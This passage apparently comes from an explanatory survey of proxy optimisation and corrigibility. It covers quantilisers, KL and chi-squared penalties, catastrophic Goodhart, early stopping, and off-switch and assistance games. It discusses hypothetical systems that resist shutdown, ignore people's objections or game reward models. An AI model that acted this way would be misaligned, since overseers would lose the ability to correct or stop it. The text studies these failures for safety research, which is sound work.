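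After a long time at the low price, the best-fitting line predicts 10 sales at the high price and therefore revenue of 100, so the monopolist switches. It then sells only 2 units at the high price. The lines that fit this result predict revenue of between 54 and 60 at the low price, so the monopolist switches back. In the only equilibrium, the monopolist mixes the two prices and charges the high price one time in 36, which loses it about 2% of the possible revenue.

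Posterior sampling, the method the office used to compare two kinds of closure, can behave either way. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, study a sampler with two wrong models that recommend different actions. If each action produces data that favour the model recommending it, the sampler settles permanently on one model, and which one depends on chance early in the process. If each action produces data that favour the other model, the sampler keeps switching between them indefinitely. If one model fits better whichever action the sampler takes, the sampler settles on that model.

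In the pricing example, a firm that overestimates how sensitive buyers are to price always settles on one price. A firm that underestimates it may never settle. When it charges the high price, it sells less than either of its two models predicts, which favours the model that recommends the low price. When it charges the low price, it sells more than either predicts, which favours the model that recommends the high price.

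### Growing more cautious as the models fit worse

All these agents trust their list of models, however badly the models fit. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, proposes an agent that becomes more cautious as the fit gets worse. It values an action as follows:

value = average over models q of the minimum over p of [E(p) + KL(p, q) / λ].

Here E(p) is the action's expected payoff if outcomes follow the distribution p, and KL(p, q) is the KL divergence of p from the model q. For each model, the agent looks for a nearby distribution under which the action does badly. The number λ measures how concerned the agent is that its models are wrong. When λ is close to zero, even a slight departure from the model carries a large penalty, so the agent trusts the model. When λ is large, the agent plans for something close to the worst case.

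The concern comes from the data:

λ = L / (c × t),

where t is the number of observations and L measures how much better a wider set of distributions explains them than the agent's best model does. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the two likelihoods. The constant c sets how much misfit the agent tolerates.

Lanzani gives the example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The agent considers two models, one with a 90% chance of heads and one with a 40% chance. Each round, it can bet on heads or tails to win or lose 1 point, or sit out and score 0. An ordinary Bayesian agent settles on the 40% model, which is closer to the truth, so it bets on tails and loses an average of 0.2 points per round.

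For an agent that follows Lanzani's rule, λ approaches 0.081/c. Under the 40% model, the bet on tails is worth 0.2 with no concern (λ = 0), and its value falls to zero at λ = 0.405. The agent therefore ends up declining the bet if c is below 0.2 and keeps losing money if c is above 0.2. Caution can stop the losses but doesn't add the missing model, so the agent never makes the winning bet on heads.

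Lanzani proves that for each decision problem of a certain kind, some value of c ensures that, in the long run, the agent earns nearly as much as the safest action guarantees, and does nearly as well as possible if one of its models is close to correct. The proof requires a single model to fit best whatever the agent does. The right value of c can differ between problems, as the coin example suggests.

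If the agent is too lenient about how poorly its models fit the data, it stops being concerned that they are wrong and can settle only on a Berk–Nash equilibrium. An agent that is too demanding ends up planning for the worst case even when its models are only slightly wrong.

Caution can move an agent towards or away from the best action, depending on what its model leaves out. A firm that ignores its own effect on prices produces too much, so caution helps by making it produce less. But a buyer who doesn't realise that higher bids attract better goods already bids too little. Caution makes not trading more attractive to this buyer, so the market may collapse completely.

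An incomplete model can also lead to cycles between actions. In Lanzani's model of monetary policy, a central bank's models explain the results of a conservative policy well, so the bank worries less that they are wrong and tries an aggressive policy. The models explain the results of that policy badly, so the bank returns to the conservative one.

The method can only respond when the model fits the data poorly. The overconfident worker and the low-output seller both have beliefs that match their own results exactly, so their concern would fall to zero and they would keep choosing the same effort and output. To find the mistake, they would have to try a different level, which they expect to leave them worse off. The health office's forecasts of recorded infections are accurate too, so lost wages and schooling would never raise λ.

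## Designs that limit how hard the system optimises

Designers who suspect that a proxy leaves something out, but don't know what, can limit how hard the system optimises the proxy. Most such designs start from a *base distribution*, a trusted, ordinary spread of choices, and limit how far the proxy can shift it.

Suppose the health office's staff are now more active than in the earlier examples. Left to themselves, they would order targeted testing in 60% of outbreaks, a partial closure in 30% and a full closure in 1%, and do nothing in the other 9%. Their choices are worth 20.4 points to residents on average.

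### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design called a *quantiliser* in a paper for a 2016 workshop. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantiliser chooses at random from the top-scoring fraction of a base distribution. If that fraction is q, it works like this:

1. Rank the actions by proxy score.
2. Starting from the top, keep actions until their base probabilities add up to q. Keep only part of the last action's probability if necessary.
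3. Divide the kept probabilities by q, so that they add up to 1, and choose at random.

At q = 0.4, the office keeps the 1% for full closure, the 30% for partial closure and 9 of the 60 percentage points for testing. Dividing by 0.4 gives 2.5%, 75% and 22.5%.

| q | Testing | Partial closure | Full closure | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the staff's own choices) | 60% | 30% | 1% | 39.6 | 20.4 |
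| 0.4 | 22.5% | 75% | 2.5% | 47.9 | 25.5 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 90% | 10% | 50.5 | 21 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 55 | −60 |

The true value peaks at 27.1 when q is 0.31, because the quantiliser then keeps all the closures and nothing else. If q is below about 0.09, residents would be better off with the staff's own choices.

The case for quantilisers rests on a limit on harm. Let B(a) be the base probability of an action a, P(a) the quantiliser's probability, and h(a) the harm the action does, which is never negative. Because step 3 divides by q, no action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was, so P(a) ≤ B(a)/q. Therefore

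expected harm = Σ P(a) h(a) ≤ Σ [B(a)/q] h(a) = (1/q) × the base's expected harm.

This limit holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. If we count only the 60-point loss from full closure as harm, the staff cause 0.6 points of harm on average. At q = 0.1 the limit is 6 points, and the office reaches it because full closure is at the top of the ranking.

Taylor also proved that quantilisers are the best strategies with this kind of limit, because any strategy that makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as the base does will exceed the limit if all the harm comes from that action. Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit, with n in place of 1/q, because n draws can make an action at most n times as likely.

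A quantiliser's chance of doing something extreme depends on how rare extreme actions are in the base distribution compared with q. *Explained simply quantilizers*, an online introduction, concludes that this chance is minuscule, but the chance of full closure at q = 0.1 is ten per cent. If the staff ordered full closures only once in 10,000 outbreaks, the same quantiliser would order one at most once in 1,000.

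### How much the guarantee is worth

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits the true value of an action into its proxy score and a hidden part. If the hidden part is never positive, and the people who supply the base distribution lose at most k points to it on average, then

average true value ≥ average proxy score − k/q.

*When to use quantilization* bases the assumption about k on the idea that teachers may forget to mention some possible failures, but shouldn't leave out the mistakes they often make themselves.

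In the office, the hidden parts are 0, −20, −20 and −115, and the staff lose 19.15 points to them on average. At q = 0.4, the formula guarantees a true value of only 47.9 − 19.15/0.4, or about zero, although the actual figure is 25.5. The guarantee is weak because it must hold even if all the hidden losses come from the actions the quantiliser keeps. The best guarantee is 22.4, at q = 0.91, where the quantiliser only rules out doing nothing, so an office that trusted only the guarantee would hardly optimise at all.

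The guarantee also fails if the proxy can greatly underestimate some actions. The staff's average might then look acceptable only because some actions that the quantiliser discards have hidden benefits. Carey proves that when the hidden part has a lower limit but no upper one, either copying people or maximising the proxy gives a better guarantee than quantilising. When it has neither limit, only copying gives any guarantee.

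Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks:

- **A car between two hills:** the proxy rewarded being further to the right, and the true goal was to reach the finish quickly.
- **A hopping robot:** the proxy rewarded leaning forward, and the true goal was to keep moving without falling.
- **Video pinball:** the proxy was the game score, and the true goal excluded points won by trapping the ball between two bumpers.

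The quantilisers learned from between 380 and 3,835 recordings of people performing each task. On all three tasks they beat a system trained to maximise the proxy. They clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. The theory offered a guarantee only for pinball, one of those two, so it was a poor guide to where quantilising would help. A learned quantiliser only approximates the distribution in the proof, which may explain some of the mismatch between the theory and the results.

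Repeated decisions weaken the limit on harm. If the office quantilises separately on each of ten days with q = 0.5, a ten-day sequence of actions can become 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as likely as it was when the staff chose. Quantilising once over complete ten-day plans would keep the factor at 2, but the office would need a base distribution over plans.

Demski and Garrabrant ask where trusted distributions would come from and how anyone would choose q. They warn that reducing q will seem to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly. The office's true value falls from 21 to zero as q is reduced from 0.1 to 0.03, while the proxy score rises by less than two points.

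An agent that aims only for a good enough result might also build a maximiser to get it. MIRI replies that a quantiliser will rarely do this if building a maximiser is very unusual under the base distribution. It might not be unusual for a system that copies AI engineers. Demski and Garrabrant add that a quantiliser has no special reason to keep quantilising when it improves itself or builds a successor.

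### KL penalties

Developers of language models usually limit optimisation with the KL penalty described earlier. Under the ideal policy for such a penalty, each action's probability is proportional to

base probability × exp(λ × proxy score),

where λ is now the optimisation pressure, equal to 1/β in the earlier version of the formula. At λ = 0, the system copies the base distribution.

| λ | Testing | Partial closure | Full closure | Average proxy score | Average true value |
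|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 1% | 39.6 | 20.4 |
| 0.1 | 41% | 56% | 3% | 46.0 | 23.1 |
| 0.5 | 1% | 70% | 29% | 51.3 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 0% | 17% | 83% | 54.2 | −44.9 |

The best true value the KL penalty can achieve is about 23.1, compared with 27.1 for the best quantiliser. At those settings, both give full closure a probability of about 3%. The quantiliser puts all the remaining probability on partial closure, but the KL penalty still leaves 41% on testing because it raises probabilities gradually as scores increase. With other scores, the KL penalty could do better than the quantiliser.

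More importantly, a KL penalty, unlike a quantiliser, sets no fixed limit on how much more likely an action can become. Suppose the staff would order a full closure only once in a million outbreaks, but full closure scores 20 points higher on the proxy than partial closure. At λ = 1, the system would order a full closure 99.9% of the time. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 would do so once in 100,000 outbreaks, however high the score.

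### Why a little pressure can help

In the office, gentle optimisation improves on the staff's choices even though full optimisation is disastrous. Marklund and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Their base distribution is an even mixture of the best policies available to someone with no information about the environment or the designers' preferences. If some of these policies would turn out better than others, then however few bits of information about people's preferences the designers can supply, there is a proxy that needs no more than those bits, and a λ above zero, for which the system does better than the base.

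The proof concerns small increases in λ from zero. These shift probability towards actions with above-average proxy scores, so the true value initially changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the proxy and the true value under the base distribution. If that covariance is positive, a small enough increase in λ raises the true value. In the office example, the covariance is about 90, and raising λ from 0 to 0.01 increases the true value from 20.4 to 21.2.

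This is consistent with the earlier theorem from the same paper that a safe objective may need a huge amount of information. That theorem applies to a system that optimises fully, whereas a system that barely optimises needs only a proxy that points in roughly the right direction.

The result shows that a suitable proxy exists, but the designers' own proxy may not be suitable. The proof uses a scaled-down copy of the true reward plus random noise that is independent of it, whereas real proxies, like the office's, have systematic errors. The proof also covers only values of λ close to zero. It shows that some safe setting exists, but not how to find it, how large the improvement can be or when the improvement ends.

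### Heavy-tailed errors and KL penalties

A KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy sometimes makes enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when proxy scores under the base distribution have a heavy tail, a policy can have an average score as high as we like while its KL divergence from the base is as close to zero as we like.

Suppose a language model's answers have errors in their proxy scores, and the policy behaves normally except that, with probability 10/t, it gives an answer with an error above t. This adds at least 10 points to the average proxy score. The resulting KL divergence depends on how rare such answers were to begin with.

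| Size of error (t) | Chance of giving such an answer | KL divergence if the base chance is 1/t³ (heavy tail) | KL divergence if the base chance is e⁻ᵗ (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, the policy in the last row gets its extra 10 points while barely diverging from the base model. It gives an absurdly overrated answer once in 100,000 times and otherwise behaves the same, so users gain nothing from the optimisation. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although users are no worse off than with the base model.

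If the errors have a light tail and don't depend on the true value, a KL penalty works much better. Kwa and colleagues prove that in this case, if the true value has no upper limit, it rises without limit as the penalty weakens.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and another 16,000 sequences written by a chatbot with Starling alone. Most of the results looked roughly normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, but its scores for the chatbot's text, which is closer to what training would produce, had a light tail.

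Because random sampling rarely finds extreme cases, they then searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one scored 2.24, compared with a base average of 0.33. A policy that used it 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 points, for a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. In the heavy-tailed case, by contrast, a policy can gain a lot of reward with little divergence.

This is reassuring about those two models, but they are small, and a better search might find worse errors. Light-tailed scores also suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. And the theory doesn't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, because light-tailed, independent errors shouldn't produce one. Kwa and colleagues think the decline probably occurs because real errors depend on the true value, as they do in the health office, where no proxy score exceeds 55 and so the tail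 can't be heavy.

The proof does not show that training would find the policies it describes. Many other families of policies also score well, and which one training finds depends on how it proceeds. Developers can also rule out the policies in the proof by capping the reward, but a cap hides real differences between large values. For example, a trading system with capped rewards would receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

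### A stronger penalty on rare actions

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from the idea that designers choose a proxy because it goes along with the true goal in ordinary behaviour. They require the proxy and the true reward to have a positive correlation, r, under the base policy. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and getting a lower true reward than the base policy gets.

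They recommend replacing KL divergence with *chi-squared divergence*. For a single decision this is

χ² = Σ P(a)² / B(a) − 1.

Chi-squared divergence penalises rare actions much more heavily than KL divergence does. If the staff order a full closure in 1 of every 100 outbreaks, a policy of always ordering one has a KL divergence of 4.6 from the staff's choices and a chi-squared divergence of 99. If the staff ordered full closures once in a million outbreaks, the KL divergence would triple to 13.8, but the chi-squared divergence would rise to about a million.

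Their main theorem gives a lower limit on the change in true reward:

true gain / σ(true) ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain / σ(proxy) − √((1 − r²) χ²)],

where both gains are relative to the base policy and σ is the standard deviation under it. The policy must also never do anything that the base policy never does. If the right-hand side is above zero, the true reward has improved, even though nobody has measured it. A higher correlation makes the penalty smaller, so the designers can optimise further.

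In the office, r is about 0.60. The policy that maximises the right-hand side orders testing 59% of the time, a partial closure 39% and a full closure 1.5%. The theorem guarantees a true value of at least 21.7, and the actual value is 22.8. This guarantee is close to the actual value, unlike the quantiliser's at q = 0.4.

Estimating r is difficult. The figure of 0.60 includes the harm from full closures, which make up only 1% of the staff's choices. An office that had never seen a full closure would estimate r at 0.97 and use less than a third of the recommended penalty, so the formula would guarantee nothing about full closures.

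The usual penalty compares the two policies' action probabilities in each situation. For systems that act repeatedly, Laidlaw and colleagues also propose comparing how often the two policies end up in each situation and take each action there. Their example is a system that controls insulin for people with diabetes, with a proxy that puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less insulin each time barely changes the action probabilities, but over many doses it can take patients' glucose far outside the healthy range.

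The penalties were compared in five simulations. One was a pandemic simulator in which the system set the level of restrictions and the proxy left out their political downsides. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher numbers are better.

| Simulation | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | Trained on the true reward |
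|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Every system did worse than its base policy without a penalty and better than it with the chi-squared penalty. For traffic and glucose, the penalised system achieved about 85% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. For the pandemic it achieved only 11%, so the penalty ruled out most of the possible benefit.

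Much of the benefit comes from comparing situations, not from using chi-squared divergence. In the glucose simulation, a KL penalty on situations and actions scored −48.9, nearly as good as the chi-squared penalty's −47.6. For the chatbot, where the two kinds of comparison are equivalent, the difference between 16.81 and 16.94 is small compared with the variation between runs. Laidlaw and colleagues report each method at its best penalty strength, which they could identify only because they knew the true reward. The chi-squared penalty worked well over a wider range of strengths, which would help designers who have to guess the right one.

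### Stopping early

Designers can also leave the objective unchanged and stop training before the true reward starts to fall. Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from the geometry described earlier, in which the possible policies form a flat-sided region and a reward is a direction across it.

Training starts inside the region and moves in the direction of the proxy. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°, the true reward rises too. When training reaches a wall, it moves along the wall in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, which may lower the true reward. Each further wall forces another turn, and the proxy rises more slowly for the same distance travelled.

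Designers can use the slowdown to decide when to stop training. Suppose they know that the true reward is at most θ degrees away from the proxy, and training is now moving at an angle φ to the proxy. In the worst case, the true reward is φ + θ degrees away from the direction of travel, and it falls if that total is more than 90°. This happens when cos φ < sin θ. Since cos φ is the proxy's current rate of increase as a share of the fastest possible rate, designers should stop training when that share drops below sin θ. The threshold is half the fastest rate if θ is 30°, and about 17% of it if θ is 10°.

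In the experiments with random proxies, where the true reward fell in 19.3% of cases, this rule prevented every fall. But stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. In the roughly four in five cases where the true reward would never have fallen, stopping could only lose reward or make no difference. This happens because the rule must stop early enough to prevent a fall for every true reward within θ degrees, and most of them would have kept rising. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend it mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

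The rule also depends on θ being large enough. For a single decision such as the office's, the cosine of the angle is the ordinary correlation between the proxy and the true value across the options. That correlation is 0.99 over the three familiar responses, an angle of about 8°, but −0.21 when full closure is included, an angle of about 102°. An office that started with an equal chance of each response and used 8° would stop with a 60% chance of full closure and a true value of −24. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ with expert judgements of the true reward, which would help here only if the experts considered full closure.

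### Finding the breaking point

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the point at which optimisation becomes harmful before reaching it. Their argument has four steps:

1. Training never produces a model that fully satisfies its objective, because data, computing power and the model's capacity are all limited.
2. The objective is itself only a proxy, because people can't write down everything they want.
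3. Whether further optimisation helps or harms depends on how the gap between the proxy and the true goal behaves at extreme scores, as the work on heavy tails shows.
4. Measuring that behaviour would require a formula for the true goal, which nobody has.

They conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation, either by stopping training with a safety margin or restricting the model's size. They think harmful over-optimisation is a plausible default for such systems, and that humans could irreversibly lose control as a result.

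The fourth step is too strong. People can judge samples of a system's behaviour without a formula for what they want, and Gao and colleagues found smooth curves that a developer could fit to such judgements. The claim about the default also goes beyond the evidence. The mathematical results cover only particular families of distributions, the two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light tails, and most of Karwowski and colleagues' proxies caused no fall. But those proxies were random, and none of this evidence comes from a system powerful enough to resist correction.

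Sampling has a serious weakness when the harm is rare. At q = 0.31, the office's best setting, the quantiliser orders a full closure about once in 31 outbreaks. Officials who lowered q gradually and watched how residents fared might see many good results before the first disaster. They could learn more safely by asking experts to assess full closure in advance, but experts can assess only disasters that someone has thought of.

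The argument by Maier and colleagues also makes their remedy harder to apply. If nobody can locate the breaking point, nobody can tell how large a safety margin has to be or whether a given limit falls before that point. The case for limiting optimisation is therefore stronger than the case for any particular limit.

### Capping capability

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed limiting how intelligent AI systems may become, whatever their objectives. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI laboratories to agree on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards in place before each step up. Such a cap might prevent a system from finding the most extreme options, but it wouldn't stop a permitted system from maximising a bad proxy. The health office's system, for example, needs very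 little intelligence to choose full closure.

A cap also needs a measure of capability. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues for *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a number that developers could compare and use in shared safety standards. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI measures perplexity before the later stages of training begin, using private code that it keeps out of training. The loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5. By the time it had fallen to about 0.76, models were solving open problems in mathematics. Under Pachocki's proposal, laboratories wouldn't cross the first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone.

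Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December with his company's figures. He pointed out that laboratories' scores aren't comparable because each laboratory uses its own code. He also warned that a cap on this measure would lead laboratories to rely more on reinforcement learning, which comes later and may be more dangerous. In an example the Rupture Brief takes from his figures, GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability, because o1 improved after the stage that perplexity measures.

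The measure might also be easy to game. A laboratory could stay under a limit by switching to test code that is harder to predict, which would raise its loss without making the model less capable. Perplexity may have tracked capability well while OpenAI was only recording it, but a limit would give every laboratory a reason to weaken that relationship.

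## Designs that keep the objective open to correction

A quantiliser or a KL penalty weakens the effect of a bad proxy but leaves the proxy in place. Other designs let people correct the objective while the system is in use. In the most studied of these, the system tries to do what a person wants instead of optimising a fixed objective. It starts out uncertain what the person wants and learns from what they do.

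*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) set this up as a game between a person and a robot, which researchers now call an *assistance game*. Both players receive the same reward, but only the person knows what produces it. The robot can do well only by finding out, which gives it a reason to learn and the person a reason to teach, without anyone programming either behaviour.

### Asking before acting

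*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through a simple example from a 2019 book by Stuart Russell. Alice's computer assistant could book her an expensive hotel. Not booking is worth 0 to her, and the assistant treats every value from −40 to 60 as equally likely for booking.

If it books without asking, the average value is 10. If it asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice likes the hotel and says yes, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average. Otherwise she says no and the value is 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average. This is 8 more than booking without asking, because asking avoids the 40% chance of a booking worth −20 on average.

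Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, prove a general version. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while a person decides whether to switch it off. If the plan is worth U to the person, and the person always decides correctly, waiting beats the robot's best alternative by

the smaller of E[max(U, 0)] and E[max(−U, 0)].

For the hotel, these are 18 and 8. The smaller one is never negative, and it is above zero whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. The robot therefore has no reason to disable its off switch.

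This works because the person's decision carries information about U. If the robot treated being switched off as a random event unrelated to U, waiting would only give it a mixture of acting and not acting. That mixture could never beat the better of the two, as with the driver's coin flip at the stop sign.

The benefit of asking shrinks as the assistant learns more about Alice.

| Values the assistant considers possible | Booking at once | Asking first | Benefit of asking |
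|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| −10 to 50 | 20 | 20.8 | 0.8 |
| 10 to 30 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

In the last row, the assistant is still unsure how much Alice would like the hotel, but it is sure she would say yes. If asking has any downside, even taking a moment of her time, it will book without asking.

Now suppose the hotel is really worth −20 to Alice. The assistant's first range included that value, but its final range doesn't. Perhaps it watched her stay in expensive hotels on trips when the cheaper ones were full, and wrongly assumed that she had a choice. It books the hotel with full confidence, expecting a value of 20. If Alice protested, the assistant could only interpret her protest as a mistake.

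### Fully updated deference

A system that is uncertain about its objective accepts correction because people know something that it doesn't. Once it has learned all it expects to learn from them, it no longer has that reason to accept correction, and it pursues the objective it has arrived at as firmly as if designers had fixed it from the start. Researchers at MIRI call this the problem of *fully updated deference*. A system that expects to reach that point may also resist being switched off earlier, because it estimates that it would do better to stay on, finish learning and then act.

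Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the argument with a system that has become certain that people want the universe filled with paperclips, but is unsure what colour they prefer. When people try to switch it off, it asks for their favourite colour and then carries on. It is uncertain only about colour, so it has no reason to consult them about anything else.

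The same article reports an exchange between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI. Russell objected that the paperclip system could exist only if its designers gave it a prior that assigned zero probability to everything else people might want. Even a prior that excluded people's true objective might include one close to it. If maximising that close objective gave people 99.9% of the value they could have had, they would probably still be far better off than without the system.

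Yudkowsky replied that any learning rule anyone now knows how to state would end up far from people's real values. He also pointed out that a system will stop consulting people before it is certain if it expects to lose more by collecting further evidence than it would gain from it.

Russell's 99.9% refers to the outcome people get. A system can learn an objective close to the true one and still produce an outcome that isn't close to what people want. The railway system described earlier valued three of four settings correctly but still chose the crash. A broad prior isn't enough either, because a system can misread the evidence and rule out the truth, as the hotel assistant did even though its prior included it.

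Another reply is that a system doesn't need to defer once it has learned the right goal, which assumes that its learning procedure gives the right answer when it has enough data. If Alice does value the hotel at between 10 and 30, she loses nothing when the assistant books it without asking, and switching the assistant off would be a mistake by her standards. But people want an off switch largely because they doubt that they have such a learning procedure, and uncertainty about the objective can't replace one.

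It can still make a system safer while the system is learning. Russell also defends learning an objective as progress over writing one down, comparing it to writing a procedure for finding square roots instead of guessing the square root of a huge number. Yudkowsky agrees that a good rule for learning values would probably be much simpler than a full list of them. But he objects that this is progress towards a system that never needs correcting, rather than one that accepts correction.

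### When people's answers can mislead

The guarantee in the off-switch game also assumes that people decide well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. In their model, a robot has more reason to defer when it is more uncertain and when the person is more reliable.

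Neth shows that even a small chance of a wrong answer can make asking worse than booking. If the assistant puts the hotel's value between −10 and 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5 if Alice answers reliably. Now suppose that, with probability ε, her answer is the opposite of what she wants, perhaps because the assistant mishears her or she is deceiving herself. Asking is then worth 40.5 − 41ε, which is less than booking once ε exceeds about 1.2%. With the original range of −40 to 60, asking would remain better until the error rate reached about 31%.

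A system can also take a person's objection into account and still act against it. At an error rate of 2%, an assistant that heard Alice say no would be 84% sure that she disliked the hotel. It would still book, because on average she loses only 5 points from a hotel she dislikes and gains 45 from one she likes.

Ignoring an unreliable answer is sensible if the assistant started with reasonable probabilities. But Neth argues that the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from having to get such details right, and a good prior over people's preferences is presumably as hard to specify as a good reward. He worries more about cases like Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. A system that was confident enough in the plan, and slightly doubtful of people's answers, would go ahead without asking.

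His other argument is that some systems may not value information. The mathematician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes a decision worse on average, but the proof assumes an agent that maximises expected value and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case can prefer not to receive information, because evidence is sometimes misleading. Exact updating is also too hard to compute in general, so a realistic system should expect to make some errors.

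A person can give a good answer and still fail to change the outcome. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot taking turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. After two blocks, the shape the person wants needs the next block at the side. The other shape needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order, so a block at the side fits both shapes.

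A standard goal-inferring robot assumes that people act as if they were working alone. Someone who wanted the second shape would then go to the side half the time, so a side move is only twice as likely under the first shape as under the second. If the robot starts by giving the wanted shape a probability b, a side move raises it to

2b / (1 + b).

With b at 25%, the result is 40%, so the robot still puts the next block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the person placed a block on top, that would only confirm the robot's mistake. Whenever b is below one third, no move by the person can prevent the wrong shape.

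Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose a robot that treats each of a person's moves as a deliberate signal. For example, if a person is building one of two shapes from blocks, placing a block on top would clearly signal the second shape, so the robot takes a block placed at the side to mean the first. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this robot can identify the goal in one step for a particular class of tasks. Assistance games in general are too complex to solve exactly, and other researchers worry that the robot may see signals where people intended none. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that it is at least more responsive to people than the standard robot.

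When the signals come from many people, they may also be dishonest. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) considers a robot that tries to maximise the total benefit to several people who want different things. Impossibility theorems about voting apply to such games, which suggests that people may misrepresent their preferences to get a better result for themselves. They have less incentive to mislead if they must demonstrate their preferences by living with their own choices, because they then lose something by lying.

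### Incomplete preferences

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proposes changing what people can tell the system. When language models are trained on preferences, a person usually has to pick the better of two answers and can't say that neither is better.

Suppose Alice cares about comfort and location. One hotel scores 8 for comfort and 2 for location, and another scores 3 and 7. She prefers the first if she gives comfort more than half the weight. If her weighting varies around a half, she may choose the first hotel on Monday and the second on Tuesday. A system that assumes she has a single scale of value would treat her as someone who makes mistakes. If it is also sure it knows her preferences, it would have no reason to defer to her.

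Benavoli and colleagues would let a person answer that she can't compare two options. The system then learns a separate scale for each thing she cares about, and ranks one option above another only if it is better on those scales taken together, for example by being better on all of them. They prove that if she is rational, no other action is clearly better than deferring to her. This is weaker than the result for a single scale, where deferring is always the best action for an uncertain system, because other actions may also have no clearly better alternative.

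They also tested whether a system defers when it keeps no record of its uncertainty. In 1,000 simulations, systems learned a person's preferences from 30 error-prone choices. The system that kept only a single best estimate, as an ordinary neural network does, never deferred, while three that tracked their uncertainty in different ways all deferred some of the time.

The proposal includes a shutdown rule that doesn't depend on uncertainty, which can run out. If a designer gives a system 1,000 points for obeying an instruction to shut down, a system with 101 unfinished tasks worth 10 points each would still gain by disobeying. A long enough list of tasks can outweigh any finite bonus. Benavoli and colleagues therefore give obedience strict priority, so the system considers its tasks only when choosing between equally obedient options.

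Strict priorities can make a system useless if the top rule is vague or if every action carries some risk of breaking it. A robot that put "do not kill" above everything might refuse to drive, since any journey could end in a fatal accident. Benavoli and colleagues argue that "shut down when told" is clear enough to avoid most of this trouble, provided someone has made shutting down safe. They leave open how to build such priorities into a trained system.

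### Changing the proxy over time

Designers who can't give a system a complete objective may be able to replace an incomplete one before it does much harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add to their model a person who looks at the state of the world at regular intervals, then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the system off. They assume that the system lowers a feature the proxy omits only to raise one that it includes. Without that assumption, the only safe choice would be to switch the system off immediately.

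The rules for choosing a new proxy depend on each feature's sensitivity, the true value of spending one more unit on it. The first rule is to include the most sensitive features in the proxy. A small step then brings a real gain, because the system takes resources from places where people miss them less. The second rule is to include both the most and least sensitive features and hold everything else fixed. Repeating this second procedure leads to the best possible state.

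Suppose the recommendation system has the same limit on resources as before, but its four features start at 1, 5, 5 and 7. The first rule is applied with a proxy that counts one feature, and the system happens to take resources from engagement quality.

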